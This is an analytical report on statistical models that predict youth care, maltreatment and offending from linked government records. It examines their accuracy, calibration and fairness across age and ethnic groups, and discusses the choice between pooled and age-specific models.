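*Predicting youth care between 0 to 4 years of age* (Schreuder, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a model gains by waiting for the child's own records to build up. It makes predictions at four points for 776,559 Dutch births from 2015 to 2019. Youth care is mostly professional help with family conflict or a child's psychological or behavioural problems, but it also includes court-ordered supervision and residential care away from home. During follow-up, 4.2% of the children entered some form of youth care and 0.5% entered residential care.

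The researchers chose 51 candidate predictors covering the neighbourhood, the household, the parents' health and the births themselves. They used Cox regression, which estimates how each predictor multiplies the rate at which an event occurs, and then built shorter models by discarding weak predictors. Across the full and short versions, the AUC ranged from 0.759 to 0.798 for any youth care and from 0.934 to 0.953 for residential care. The short models gave:

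| Time of prediction | Any youth care | Residential care |
|---|---|---|
| One year before birth | 0.760 | 0.935 |
| At birth | 0.780 | 0.943 |
| One year after birth | 0.795 | 0.949 |
| Two years after birth | 0.798 | 0.951 |

The later models cover fewer children and a shorter stretch of childhood, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, a model that used only data on the parents, their home and any earlier births did nearly as well as one that also used two years of data on the child. Schreuder and colleagues recommend using the models early for that reason.

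From the first birthday onward, the number of earlier youth care interventions was the strongest predictor. The later short models dropped 15 variables that the earlier ones had used, including the father's job status and whether the mother was under 20. Schreuder and colleagues conclude that earlier youth care alone can replace all 15. Some variables may also have been dropped because the later models had fewer cases, which makes a weak predictor less likely to pass the same significance test.

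A larger concern is that the swap may help only with children who have already received youth care. Among children who entered youth care after their first birthday, only 15.5% had received it before. For the other 84.5%, the new predictor was zero, as it was for nearly all the children who never entered youth care. The full model, which kept every variable, had almost the same overall AUC, but that doesn't show how well the short model ranks children with no earlier care. Developers should check its performance in that group before discarding the parents' details.

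If an agency flagged the 10% of children with the highest scores, the positive predictive value for any youth care would be 16.4% with the prenatal model and 17.9% with the age-two model, or about five children wrongly flagged for each one correctly flagged. For residential care, the positive predictive value would be 4.1% and 2.8%, despite AUCs around 0.94 and 0.95. It is lower at age two because fewer children enter residential care in the remaining time.

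These percentages probably underestimate youth care use by age five. Follow-up stopped at the end of 2019, so the researchers observed children born in 2019 for less than a year and counted any who entered youth care later as having none. The model from age two gave every child in its top tenth at least a 22.2% chance of youth care before the fifth birthday. But most flagged families would never have needed the service, and Schreuder and colleagues accept the models only for help that places very little burden on such families.

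Better registers would still have gaps. The Dutch data do not include smoking in pregnancy, the strength of the parents' social network, or how sensitively the parents respond to the child. Schreuder and colleagues expect these factors to matter a good deal, and want professionals to use a score to start a conversation with the parents rather than to make decisions.

### When the risk factors themselves change

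In the Dutch models, the child's sex became a stronger predictor with age. After allowing for the other predictors, boys entered youth care at 1.32 times the rate of girls in the model from birth, 1.54 times in the model from age one and 1.78 times in the model from age two. All three models included the child's sex, so the rise doesn't come from a newly available record. By contrast, the multiplier for having no registered father fell from 1.66 before birth to 1.18 at age two, perhaps because later records measured some of the same difficulties more directly.

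Evidence about abuse itself suggests that some risk factors are stable across ages and others change. Maguire-Jack, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *The Relative Influence of Family and Neighborhood Factors on Child Maltreatment*, followed children from 20 American cities and examined physical and psychological abuse at ages three, five and nine. Economic hardship, the mother's substance use, violence between partners and violence in the community were associated with higher risk at every age. The mother's depression and neighbours' willingness to step in were associated with risk only at some ages. A pooled model could give each factor in the first group a single weight for all ages, but it would need interactions with age for the second group.

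The relevant risk factors can also depend on whether a child has been maltreated before. *The development and validation of the Youth Actuarial Care Needs Assessment Tool* cites research that associates first maltreatment with factors such as parents' unemployment, isolation and substance abuse, and recurrence more with earlier child protection involvement, neglect and conflict between the parents. A model trained mainly on families the agency already knows will therefore tend to learn the predictors of recurrence and apply them to families new to the agency.

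The clearest picture of how predictors change over a whole childhood comes from a New South Wales study of offending, not maltreatment. In *Predicting first criminal justice contact before age 18*, Kim and Cheng (2025) predicted a young person's first proven offence, which could be dealt with by a police caution, a youth justice conference or a court finding. The results don't show how accurately a model would predict maltreatment. Kim and Cheng used records that their employer, the state's Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research (BOCSAR), had linked from seven agencies. The data covered 259,160 people born between 1998 and 2000, with up to 415 predictors. Kim and Cheng trained a separate XGBoost model for each age from birth to 17, using only information the agencies had by that age and excluding anyone who had already offended.

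At birth and at ages five and ten, the two leading predictors were being Aboriginal, which raised the predicted chance of contact by about nine percentage points on average, and being male, which raised it by about five. By age 15, neither was among the top eight predictors, six of which concerned days of suspension from school. The AUC stayed between 0.74 and 0.83 throughout, so a reader could not tell from it alone that the main predictors had changed.

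It is mostly impossible to tell from this whether risk factors change with age or only the records do. Some records, such as school suspensions, cannot exist for a baby. Others enter late for reasons unrelated to childhood. The hospital emergency data begin in 2005, and BOCSAR lists them as first available at age five. The model for 15-year-olds also leaves out the roughly 40% of eventual offenders who had already had contact, so it describes a different set of young people. Younger children's own behaviour may also matter less. *Prediction of the severity of child abuse using nationwide survey data*, which fitted separate formulas to Japanese cases aged 0–3 and 4–6, rarely found a child's problem behaviour to be a risk factor for severe abuse.

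### The 22% fall in accuracy for Aboriginal young people

Kim and Cheng report that accuracy was as much as 22% lower for Aboriginal young people. They don't label the figure as percentage points, but this makes little difference here, because from a starting accuracy of about 95%, a 22-point fall gives 73% and a relative fall of 22% gives 74%.

Most of that gap follows from the base rates. About 26% of Aboriginal young people in the cohort had contact with the justice system before 18, compared with about 5% of others. A model that flagged nobody would therefore be right for 74% of the first group and 95% of the second. BOCSAR attributes the lower accuracy to false positives, but that model would produce none and still show a gap of 21 percentage points. The AUC and positive predictive value were much the same for both groups, so the lower accuracy is poor evidence that the model ranks Aboriginal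 young people badly.

The differences in who gets flagged are stronger evidence of harm. The models flagged 20–30% of Aboriginal children at most early ages and less than 1% of other children. From birth to six, Aboriginal children made up over 99% of those flagged, though they were about 6% of the cohort. Roughly half of the flags were wrong. Kim and Cheng report a false positive rate of 10–20% for Aboriginal people, but they divide the number of false positives by everyone in the group. Dividing by only those who had no contact, as is usual, would give about 14–27%.

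Sparse records seem to explain much of this. Infants' records contained little to distinguish one child from another, so the models relied on ethnicity and factors correlated with it. They relied on ethnicity less as each child's own record grew.

Adding any one dataset improved accuracy little once the others were included. At age ten, removing a single dataset never lowered the AUC by more than about 0.02. Birth, police, fines or child protection records could each reach an AUC of 0.7 on their own, compared with 0.81 for all the datasets combined. On their own, records of out-of-home care did little better than chance, probably because so few children have any. Such records can signal high risk for those children without helping to rank the thousands who have none.

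### Linking more records in New Zealand

Barmomanesh added government datasets one at a time, using the four-year outcome and 16,223 held-out children. The LASSO model's AUC changed as follows:

| Records used | All children | Māori | Pacific | NZ European and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection and personal details | 0.707 | 0.687 | 0.640 | 0.716 |
| Plus benefits | 0.715 | 0.700 | 0.659 | 0.721 |
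| Plus parents' sentences and time on remand | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.659 | 0.722 |
| Plus parents' mental health and addiction services | 0.717 | 0.701 | 0.663 | 0.724 |
| Plus the 2018 Census | 0.719 | 0.704 | 0.661 | 0.726 |

Together, the added data raised accuracy from 66.2% to 67.4%, with benefit records supplying two-thirds of the gain. That is about 200 more children classified correctly (the thesis gives 162 because it rounds the gain to 1%). Accuracy rose more among the 5% of children with the highest scores, for whom an agency is most likely to act, from around 80% to above 85%.

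The gaps between groups followed a similar pattern. Adding benefit records cut the difference in AUC between Pacific children and the "NZ European and others" group from 0.076 to 0.063, and adding the other three datasets left it at 0.065. Barmomanesh suggests that the model had too few Pacific children to learn from, as they made up 11% of the sample. That may be right, but these results can't show whether the gap comes from too few cases or from predictors that mean something different in Pacific families.

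Adding records barely changed the false positive rate for most children. At a threshold of 50%, the model with the fewest records flagged 66% of Māori children who did not go on to have the outcome, and the model with the most records flagged 63%. Both models flagged 29% of such children in the "NZ European and others" group, so a gap of more than 30 percentage points remained. Barmomanesh compared the datasets by ethnicity but not by age, so the comparison does not show whether the extra records improved predictions for newborns.

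### What the extra records cost families

Linked records cover families unevenly. Māori children made up 55% of the New Zealand sample, but 72% of those with a father in the sentencing data and 74% of those with a mother there. A government database records a parent's therapy at a public clinic but may not record therapy the parent pays for privately. BOCSAR notes that Aboriginal children may appear in more datasets because agencies watch them more closely. The same datasets seldom record things that protect a child, such as cultural connection and support from relatives.

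Leaving ethnicity out doesn't solve this. Danish law would require leaving out both ethnicity and sex, and Rosholm and colleagues say that doing so made little difference to their results. They also warn that income and family structure can act as proxies for ethnicity.

The evidence may also be circular. If nurses at public clinics are more likely to refer children, clinic records will help to predict referral, which will make the model look more accurate when the outcome includes further referrals. Some of the New Zealand gain could come from this, and the AUC alone can't show how much. Parents might also avoid treatment if they knew that it could raise their child's score, but none of these studies measured that.

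The case for linking more datasets is strongest for children whom services have never met, and the Danish and New Zealand results agree on this. As a general rule, the case is weak. Once the New Zealand model included benefits data, adding parents' criminal sentences, mental health care and census answers together raised its AUC by only 0.004 and did not narrow the gap for Pacific children. An agency could reasonably decide that so small a gain does not justify linking those records. Adding birth records would require less data. According to James and colleagues, an agency would need only a register that identifies parents and children by a common number, which it could match to the child protection files it already holds.

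## Measuring accuracy and error group by group

Other researchers besides Barmomanesh have left age out of their comparisons. Hall, Sage and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Sophisticated Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics in Child Welfare*, found 15 studies from January 2010 to March 2020 that built a machine-learning model and recommended a way to use it. Six took ethics, equity or bias into account in the design, for example by leaving out ethnicity, but only three evaluated the model's performance on those grounds. Two compared ethnic groups, and the third measured how many referrals proved unfounded, which tests the agency more than the model. Hall and colleagues describe no comparison between ages.

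Four of the 15 studies did not report how they kept training and test cases apart, and another tested its model on its own training cases. Practice may be somewhat better than this suggests, since teams can run checks without reporting them and the review left out agencies' own reports. The later Danish and New Zealand studies give some results by group. Hall and colleagues suggest that the field may need a uniform reporting protocol. Any such protocol has to put the steps in the right order, because a mistake in setting up the test makes every resulting figure unreliable.

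### Groups, threshold and families

A developer should choose the groups before seeing any results. If a model works equally well for every group and an analyst runs 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of finding at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Age bands can follow the age cutoffs in the agency's own rules. For example, the defaults that Allegheny County DHS described in 2024 depend on whether children have turned seven or 16, so an age band of 5 to 11 would mix children for whom the same score has different consequences.

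The developer should also fix the threshold in advance, at the level the agency will use. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) reports error rates for the Allegheny models with the riskiest 25% of cases flagged. The best model flagged 61% of the children who later entered care and 19% of those who did not. But the county's high-risk label starts at a score of 18, which originally marked the riskiest 15%, so these rates don't apply to the current rule. If an agency can handle only a fixed share of cases, the developer should flag that share of all referrals combined. Flagging the riskiest 15% of each age group would test a different policy, with a separate threshold for each group.

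Next the developer divides the data into training and test cases. Allegheny County's first model had two problems at this step. The county creates a separate record for each child on a referral, and the team set aside a random 30% of records for testing, so some siblings from the same referral were split between the training and test data. Siblings share most of their parents' records and often have the same outcome, so a model trained on one child's record could more easily predict the other's outcome. The team had also picked the model's 71 predictors using all the data, including the test cases.

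Both mistakes made the published accuracy too high, although Chouldechova and colleagues say that finding them earlier would not have changed the decision to use the tool. They split the data again so that no child or referral appeared in both the training and test data, and they selected the predictors again using only the training data. The resulting copy of the model had an AUC of 0.74. Leaks like this could inflate the measured accuracy especially for babies, because a baby's file contains mostly information about the parents, which also appears in a sibling's file.

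Splitting the data by mother, as Rosholm and colleagues did, prevents most such leaks. Half-siblings who share only a father could still end up on opposite sides of the split, so an agency with good records of fathers might keep children who share either parent together.

Developers should also not use the test set until they have chosen a model. Among the 13 studies that Hall and colleagues could rate, teams that tried more algorithms tended to report better performance (a rank correlation of 0.81). Trying more algorithms may well find a better one, but a team that compares many on the same test cases will also tend to pick one that did well on those cases partly by chance.

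### What to report for each group

For each group, the developer should report the number of children and referrals, the number with the outcome, the base rate, the AUC, the calibration, and the true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value at the chosen threshold. The calibration results should show whether the model overstates or understates risk, and by how much, because overstating risk to newborns and understating it lead to opposite mistakes.

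Evaluations have to report both AUC and calibration because a model can do well on one and fail on the other. A model that gives every newborn the correct average risk is perfectly calibrated for newborns but can't help staff decide which baby to visit.

Every figure needs a confidence interval, and the number of children with the outcome often matters more than the size of the group. For a true positive rate, the approximate 95% margin of error is

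margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of children with the outcome)

In the Danish test data, about 1,649 removals followed referrals of children with a service history and about 116 followed referrals of children without one. If a model flagged 60% of the removals in each group, the 95% margin of error would be 2.4 percentage points for children with a service history and 8.9 for those without. A small age band might have only 20 removals, which would raise the margin to 21 points. An apparent gap of ten points between two such bands would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

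That formula assumes independent cases, but several referrals can concern the same child. The 34,871 Danish test referrals with a service history concern 15,267 children, an average of 2.3 referrals per child. Rosholm and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the test data, with replacement, and recalculating the AUC in each. If an analyst draws single referrals, three calls about one boy count as three separate pieces of evidence, and the interval will usually be too narrow. The analyst can solve this by drawing whole families instead.

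### Rebuilding the Danish AUC from pairs

The Danish model's overall AUC was 0.873, but it was 0.833 for referrals of children with a service history, which made up two-thirds of the total. The overall figure also includes comparisons between a child in one group and a child in the other, so it isn't a simple average of the two groups' results.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, prove that an overall AUC is a weighted average across all such combinations. The appendix to *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) sets out the same result in counts of pairs:

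overall AUC = sum over combinations of groups (share of all pairs × share of those pairs ranked correctly)

Besides the 1,765 removals, the Danish test data contain about 33,222 referrals with a history and 17,662 without one that did not lead to removal. Multiplying the counts gives the number of pairs in each combination:

| Removed child | Child not removed | Pairs (millions) | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly |
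|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | History | 54.8 | 61.0% | 83.3% |
| History | No history | 29.1 | 32.4% | 93–100% |
| No history | History | 3.9 | 4.3% | at least 48% |
| No history | No history | 2.0 | 2.3% | 90.3% |
| All | All | 89.8 | 100% | 87.3% |

The ranges in the middle rows are calculated from the other figures. Pairs within the two groups contribute 0.529 to the overall AUC, which leaves 0.345 for the mixed pairs. Mixed pairs make up 36.7% of the total, so the model must rank about 94% of them correctly. Even if it ranked every pair in the third row correctly, it would still have to rank 93% of those in the second row correctly.

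The pairs in the second row are easy to rank because removal followed 4.73% of referrals with a history and only 0.65% of those without. A model that used only whether a child had a history would rank all of those pairs correctly and reach an overall AUC of 0.64. Nearly a third of the pairs behind the headline figure test whether the model can distinguish known families from new ones, which a caseworker can do by opening the file. Ranking two children who both have long files is harder, and the model ranks 83% of those pairs correctly.

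The table also shows that a group with few removals has little influence on the overall AUC. If the model ranked the 17,778 referrals without a history randomly among themselves and everything else stayed the same, the AUC in that group would drop from 0.903 to 0.5, but the overall AUC would drop only from 0.873 to 0.864. Similarly, adding the full registers raised the AUC for children without a history by 0.044, but better ranking within that group added only 0.001 to the overall AUC.

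Reporting an AUC for each group leaves out pairs of people from different groups, which matter when an agency works down a single list. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on data from COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The model's AUC was slightly higher for black defendants (0.74) than for white defendants (0.70). But it ranked a black defendant who did not reoffend as lower risk than a white defendant who reoffended violently in only 60% of pairs, compared with 81% when the races were swapped.

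The same could happen with ages. A model might rank infants well against other infants and teenagers well against other teenagers, yet place most teenagers above most infants. A developer can check this by calculating how often an infant who entered care outranks a teenager who did not, and how often a teenager who entered care outranks an infant who did not. If the first figure is much lower, infants in danger are getting lower priority than teenagers who will stay at home.

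### Why the error rates cannot all match

After measuring the groups, a developer may want them to have the same positive predictive value, true positive rate and false positive rate. Simple arithmetic usually rules this out. With a base rate p, the share of all children whom the model flags correctly is p × TPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of children without the outcome, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

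false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova (2017) sets out this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Here it is with two invented groups of 1,000 children, a positive predictive value of 40% and a true positive rate of 50%:

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the outcome | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 150 |
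| Children without the outcome | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Flagged children are equally likely to have the outcome in both groups, and the model flags half of the children with the outcome in each. But a child without the outcome is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the second group as in the first.

The developer could lower the second group's false positive rate to 8.3% only by changing another measure. If the true positive rate stayed at 50%, the positive predictive value would have to rise to 60%, so flagged children in that group would be more likely to have the outcome than flagged children in the other. If the positive predictive value stayed at 40%, the true positive rate would have to fall to 22%, and the model would miss more than three-quarters of the children in that group with the outcome. Groups with unequal base rates can't match on all three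 measures unless the model never flags a child wrongly.

Chouldechova wrote the paper during a dispute over COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica had shown that black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely than white defendants who did not reoffend to get a high-risk label. The developer replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the disputed Florida data.

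The difference in base rates is far larger in the Danish data. If a model had the same true positive rate and positive predictive value for children with and without a service history, its false positive rate would be 7.6 times as high for children with a history. The model would look badly biased to someone who checked only false positive rates, but someone who checked only the other two measures would see no difference between the groups.

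### Finding the cause of a gap

Base rates are one of several reasons why a model's performance can differ between groups even when the model has no fault. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) concludes that even a model that predicts as well as its data allow will generally perform differently between groups, because the groups' circumstances differ.

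For example, suppose 20% of infants and 20% of teenagers in an agency's files will have the outcome, and a model gives every child exactly the right risk. Half the teenagers have a 5% risk and half have 35%. Half the infants have a 15% risk and half have 25%. The AUC is then 0.73 for teenagers and 0.58 for infants. The AUC is lower for infants because their records show smaller differences in risk, and retraining the model on the same records can't raise it.

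The same 0.15 gap could also come from too few infants in the training data or from weights that suit teenagers better. Each cause needs a different remedy, so an agency has to find the cause before it pays for a remedy.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding controlled comparisons to the figures for each group. An analyst reweights the whole population to resemble one group in some respect, recalculates performance, and compares the result with the group's actual performance. Suppose that among children who stay at home, 80% of infants and 30% of older children have no service history. The model wrongly flags 2% of those without a history and 20% of those with one, whatever their age. The false positive rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6% for infants and 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6% for older children. If the analyst gives more weight to children without a history until they make up 80%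 of the whole population, the population's false positive rate also becomes 5.6%, so the difference in histories accounts for the entire gap. If the infants' actual rate were 9%, 3.4 points would remain unexplained.

The analyst can hold the predictors, the outcome or the score equal:

| Held equal | If the gap disappears | If the gap remains |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors | The groups' different mix of records accounts for it | The same records may go with different risks in different groups |
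| Outcome | Different base rates account for it | Children with the same outcome tend to get different scores in different groups |
| Score | A given score means the same risk in each group | The model misjudges risk for some groups relative to others |

Most of the 22% accuracy gap in the New South Wales offending study seems to follow from base rates, and holding the outcome equal would test this directly. Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on American census data. Differences in the predictors explained more of the gaps between ethnic groups for predicting income than for predicting enrolment in public health insurance. For insurance, including each person's ethnic group as a predictor improved the model's predictions for nearly every group.

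Very different ages are hard to compare with this method because it relies on finding children in the rest of the population whose records resemble those of the group, and hardly any teenager's record looks like a newborn's. Pfohl and colleagues show that when groups barely overlap, holding the predictors equal will seem to explain the gap whatever its real cause. An analyst would learn more by comparing newborns with one-year-olds, and one-year-olds with two-year-olds, than newborns with everyone else.

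Analysts also can't tell from reweighting whether a model fits badly or the records contain too little information. If a model leaves out a useful predictor, it will do equally badly for similar children in every group, and holding the predictors equal will again make the gap disappear. The developer therefore also has to try a better-fitting model. If the data systematically leave out some children, such as those nobody refers, the comparison may be invalid unless the analyst knows how the omission came about.

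### When services prevent the outcome

A calibration gap can also appear because an agency helped one group more than another. Suppose 1,000 infants and 1,000 teenagers each have a 40% chance of another referral if the agency does nothing, and a model correctly predicts 40% for all of them. An investigation cuts the chance to 20%. If the agency investigates 60% of the infants and 30% of the teenagers, 28% of the infants (0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20%) and 34% of the teenagers (0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20%) are referred again.

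Compared with these records, the model seems to overstate the risk by 12 points for infants and 6 for teenagers. If the developer lowers the infants' scores to match the records, staff may stop investigating the infants whom investigations were protecting. Palusci found that American children under five received more services and had less recurrence, which fits this pattern.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, used more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County hotline to compare two models that predicted another referral within six months. They trained one on all the calls and the other only on calls that staff had closed without an investigation, so that it would estimate the risk if nobody stepped in. In a standard test against recorded outcomes, the model trained on all calls looked well calibrated and the other seemed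 to overestimate risk.

The team then estimated what would have happened to each child without an investigation. For a call that staff did not investigate, the formula is

estimated outcome = predicted risk + (actual outcome − predicted risk) / chance of no investigation

For an investigated call, the estimate is the predicted risk alone. The division gives extra weight to uninvestigated calls that resemble the investigated ones. If staff leave one in four calls of some kind uninvestigated, each uninvestigated call counts four times. A single estimate can be absurd, even above 100%, but the average over a large group is sound if either the predicted risks or the estimated chances of investigation are right, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust.

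This correction reversed the results. The model trained on closed calls was well calibrated, the model trained on all calls underestimated risk, and an apparent calibration gap between black and white children disappeared. If staff had investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, the model trained on all calls would have led them to close nearly half of the cases in which a child entered care. The model trained on closed calls would have identified 73% of those cases.

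The correction depends on two assumptions that an agency can't fully check. The first is that the data include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the later outcome. Coston and colleagues had the type of allegation and the screener's ratings of risk and danger, which helps, but no dataset includes a caller's tone of voice. The second is that every kind of call had some chance of going uninvestigated. This isn't true of allegations that the county must always investigate, so the corrected figures can't cover them.

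The correction also works only for some outcomes. An investigation can prevent another referral, but children are usually removed only after one. Coston and colleagues avoided removal as their main outcome because they couldn't tell from the records how many uninvestigated children would have entered care. A developer who predicts removal can still compare children who received family support with similar children who did not, to see whether the support prevented removal.

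### Searching for groups nobody named

All these checks cover only groups that someone has chosen. A model might be well calibrated for babies overall and for first referrals overall, yet badly wrong about babies on their first referral whose parents have recently moved. Testing every such combination by hand would produce the false alarms that choosing the groups in advance is meant to prevent.

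In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (August 2026), Neher and Wolfson propose an "unfairness tree", an automated search that takes a finished model's scores and repeatedly splits the cases into groups where the scores fit the outcomes differently. To test age, for instance, it orders the children by age and keeps running totals of actual outcomes and predicted risk, each as a share of its final total. If children under two account for 20% of all removals but only 12% of the predicted risk, the totals are eight points apart at age two. The test statistic is the largest gap at any age.

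The program then shuffles the data 500 times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. It tests every other variable the same way, using a stricter threshold when there are more variables to test. If any variable passes, the program splits the cases on the one with the strongest evidence, at the point where the gap is widest, and repeats the search within each part. It stops when no variable passes or after five levels of splits. To account for cases where treatment prevented the outcome, it can replace the recorded outcomes with estimates like those of Coston and colleagues.

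Because both totals end at 100%, the test detects only relative errors. A model that doubled every child's risk would produce no gap, so the developer should check overall calibration first.

In simulations with 1,000 cases and a fair model, the tree made a false split 4.8% of the time. When Neher and Wolfson built in an error large enough to raise a true risk of 20% to about 29% for people in both affected groups, the tree split 94% of the time, usually on a variable responsible for the error. With a smaller error, which would raise 20% to about 22%, it found a responsible variable only 6% of the time, so a small agency that finds no splits can't conclude that its model treats all groups alike.

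Neher and Wolfson also applied the method to 30,510 patients from a trial of heart attack treatments. Across all patients, six models of the risk of death had similar AUCs, between about 0.78 and 0.82, and generally good calibration. Using the trees, they still found large groups with errors in opposite directions. One model underestimated the risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. It overestimated the risk for a similar number of American patients with less severe symptoms. Most of the groups involved three or more variables, so checking one variable at a time could have missed them.

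That trial assigned treatments at random, which makes the correction for treatment much more reliable than it would be in child protection, where staff choose whom to investigate. The shuffling also treats cases as independent, so siblings and repeat referrals could produce more false alarms than the simulations suggest. Even in the trial, the program picked groups because their errors looked large, and they looked large partly by chance. Neher and Wolfson therefore call the estimates exploratory and recommend measuring each group again in data that the search did not use. They ignored groups of fewer than 50 patients when checking whether the results held up. Among Danish children with no service history, a group of 50 would usually contain no removals, so a child protection agency would need a much higher minimum.

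## Deciding between one model and separate models for age groups

If tests show that a model ranks children in one age band poorly by risk, the developer can change how the model treats age. A pooled model uses one set of weights for all children, usually with age as a predictor. A pooled model with age interactions lets some of the weights differ between age bands. Separate models share no weights. The developer trains one on infants, another on teenagers and so on, and each child gets a score from the model for their band.

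In ordinary regression, a pooled model in which the age band interacts with every predictor gives the same predictions as separate models for each band. With the 322 predictors in Barmomanesh's thesis and five age bands, either approach requires estimating about 1,600 weights, compared with about 330 for a pooled model without interactions. The two approaches differ under LASSO, because its penalty drops interactions that improve the fit too little. Where it drops one, the age bands share a weight for that predictor.

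### What separate training gains

Training a separate model for each age group helps when the same record means different things at different ages. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme case, in which one predictor forecasts the outcome perfectly in two groups but in opposite directions. A linear model that classifies everyone in the larger group correctly then misclassifies everyone in the smaller group. Adding group membership as a predictor doesn't solve this, because the first predictor still has only one weight. No single linear model can do better than chance in both groups at once, while two separate models make no errors.

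Dwork and colleagues call the worst such loss the cost of coupling:

cost of coupling = largest value, over all possible populations, of (error of the best single model − error of the best separate models)

For linear regression, using a single model instead of a separate model for each group can provably raise squared error by as much as 0.25. Assigning everyone a 50% risk also gives a squared error of 0.25, so in the worst case the single model is no more accurate than that, while the separate models predict perfectly.

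Real groups rarely differ that much. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, therefore define the benefit of splitting for a particular population as the error of the worst-served group under the best single model, minus the error of the worst-served group under the best separate models. Their single model does not use group membership. If both groups have the same mix of records, the benefit is half the average difference between the groups' true risks for the same record.

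The earlier example of parents in treatment for depression shows where the half comes from. Infants' and teenagers' removal rates differed by 4 points among the 80% of children whose parents had no treatment and by 6 points among the rest, an average of 4.4 points. The model without age predicted rates halfway between those of infants and teenagers, so its predictions were off by an average of 2.2 points for both ages. Adding age as a predictor cut the average error to 1.6 points, and interactions or separate models would cut it to zero.

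If the groups' records don't overlap, a single model that is flexible enough does as well as separate models, because it can learn each group's pattern from the part of the data where only that group appears. The records of newborns and teenagers almost meet this condition. Wang and colleagues show why flexibility matters with an example of two groups far apart on a single scale, where risk rises along the scale in one group and falls in the other. A model with one cutoff does no better than chance for at least one group, while a model with two cutoffs classifies almost everyone correctly. Separate training should therefore improve a tree-based model such as XGBoost less than a LASSO model without interactions.

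### What it costs

With unlimited data, separate models never do worse than a single model. With limited data they can, because each model learns from fewer children. In the treatment example, the true effect is ten points for infants and zero for teenagers. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, in the estimated effect for infants:

| Children in each age group | Trained on infants only | Trained on both ages |
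|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| 200 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 5.2 |

The pooled estimate averages five points, which is about five points too low, and adding more children does not correct it. The infants-only estimate is right on average but varies a lot in small samples, so with 50 children in each group it is the worse of the two.

A real model has many more weights to estimate. Wang and colleagues derive an error bound with a term that grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of the model's complexity to the number of cases in the smallest group. A group a quarter of the size therefore has about twice the uncertainty. In their experiments, they used at least 8,000 cases per group to keep small samples from affecting the results.

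*Age Specific Models to Capture the Change in Risk Factor Contribution*, a study of stroke risk, gives an example of this noise. Over ten rounds of testing, the model for patients under 50 had an average AUC of 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.16. For patients in their sixties, the average was 0.72 and the standard deviation was 0.03. Small training samples and small test samples both contribute to that variation, but either way the developer can't tell whether the model for the youngest patients performs well.

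With separate models for infants and older children, a child who turns one between two referrals is scored by a different model the second time, and the score can jump even if nothing else in the family has changed.

### Borrowing cases from other ages

A developer can also train a model for infants that gives older children some weight, but less than infants. Dwork and colleagues do this by choosing the model that minimizes

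total error for infants + θ × total error for everyone else

Setting θ to 0 gives a separate model, and setting it to 1 gives a pooled one. The developer tries several values of θ and keeps the one whose model predicts best for infants in data held back from training.

Their theory also shows when a group is large enough to need no borrowing. For the error bound they derive, θ = 0 is best when

cases in the group ≥ (2 / Δ²) × ln(2 × number of candidate models / chance of failure)

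Here Δ is the most that the difference in performance between any two models can vary from one group to another. With 550 candidate models and a 5% chance of failure, the logarithm is about 10. The group would then need 2,000 cases if Δ is 0.1 and 8,000 if it is 0.05. Groups that differ only slightly therefore need far more data before separate training is worthwhile. These are worst-case figures, and testing on held-back data is a better guide in practice.

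Dwork and colleagues tested the method with linear regression on about 45 public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no attribute to define the groups. On a number of datasets, fully separate models did much worse than a pooled model that included the group as a predictor. Borrowing data from the other group also significantly improved results on a number of datasets.

Another approach avoids fixed groups and trains a new model for each person on the most similar past cases. *Dynamic Prediction of Joint Longitudinal-Survival Models Using a Similarity-Based Approach* (2025) tested this on 3,000 held-out intensive-care patients, using the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome, where lower is better). Training on the most similar 20% of patients gave a score of 0.0548, about 4% lower than the 0.0570 from training on all patients.

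### Four clusters of New Zealand children

*Towards Improving Predictive Risk Modelling for New Zealand's Child Welfare System* (Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis, 2023) comes closest to testing this choice in child protection. The study used records of 55,287 children under 16 who were referred in 2019. Its proxy outcome was the broad one from Barmomanesh's thesis, measured over two years, and 48% of the children had it.

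Instead of choosing groups in advance, they looked for clusters of similar children using seven numbers:

- the ages of the child and the mother
- the child's earlier referrals and substantiated findings
- the days since the agency last accepted a referral about the child
- the number of other children reported at the same time, and those children's earlier referrals.

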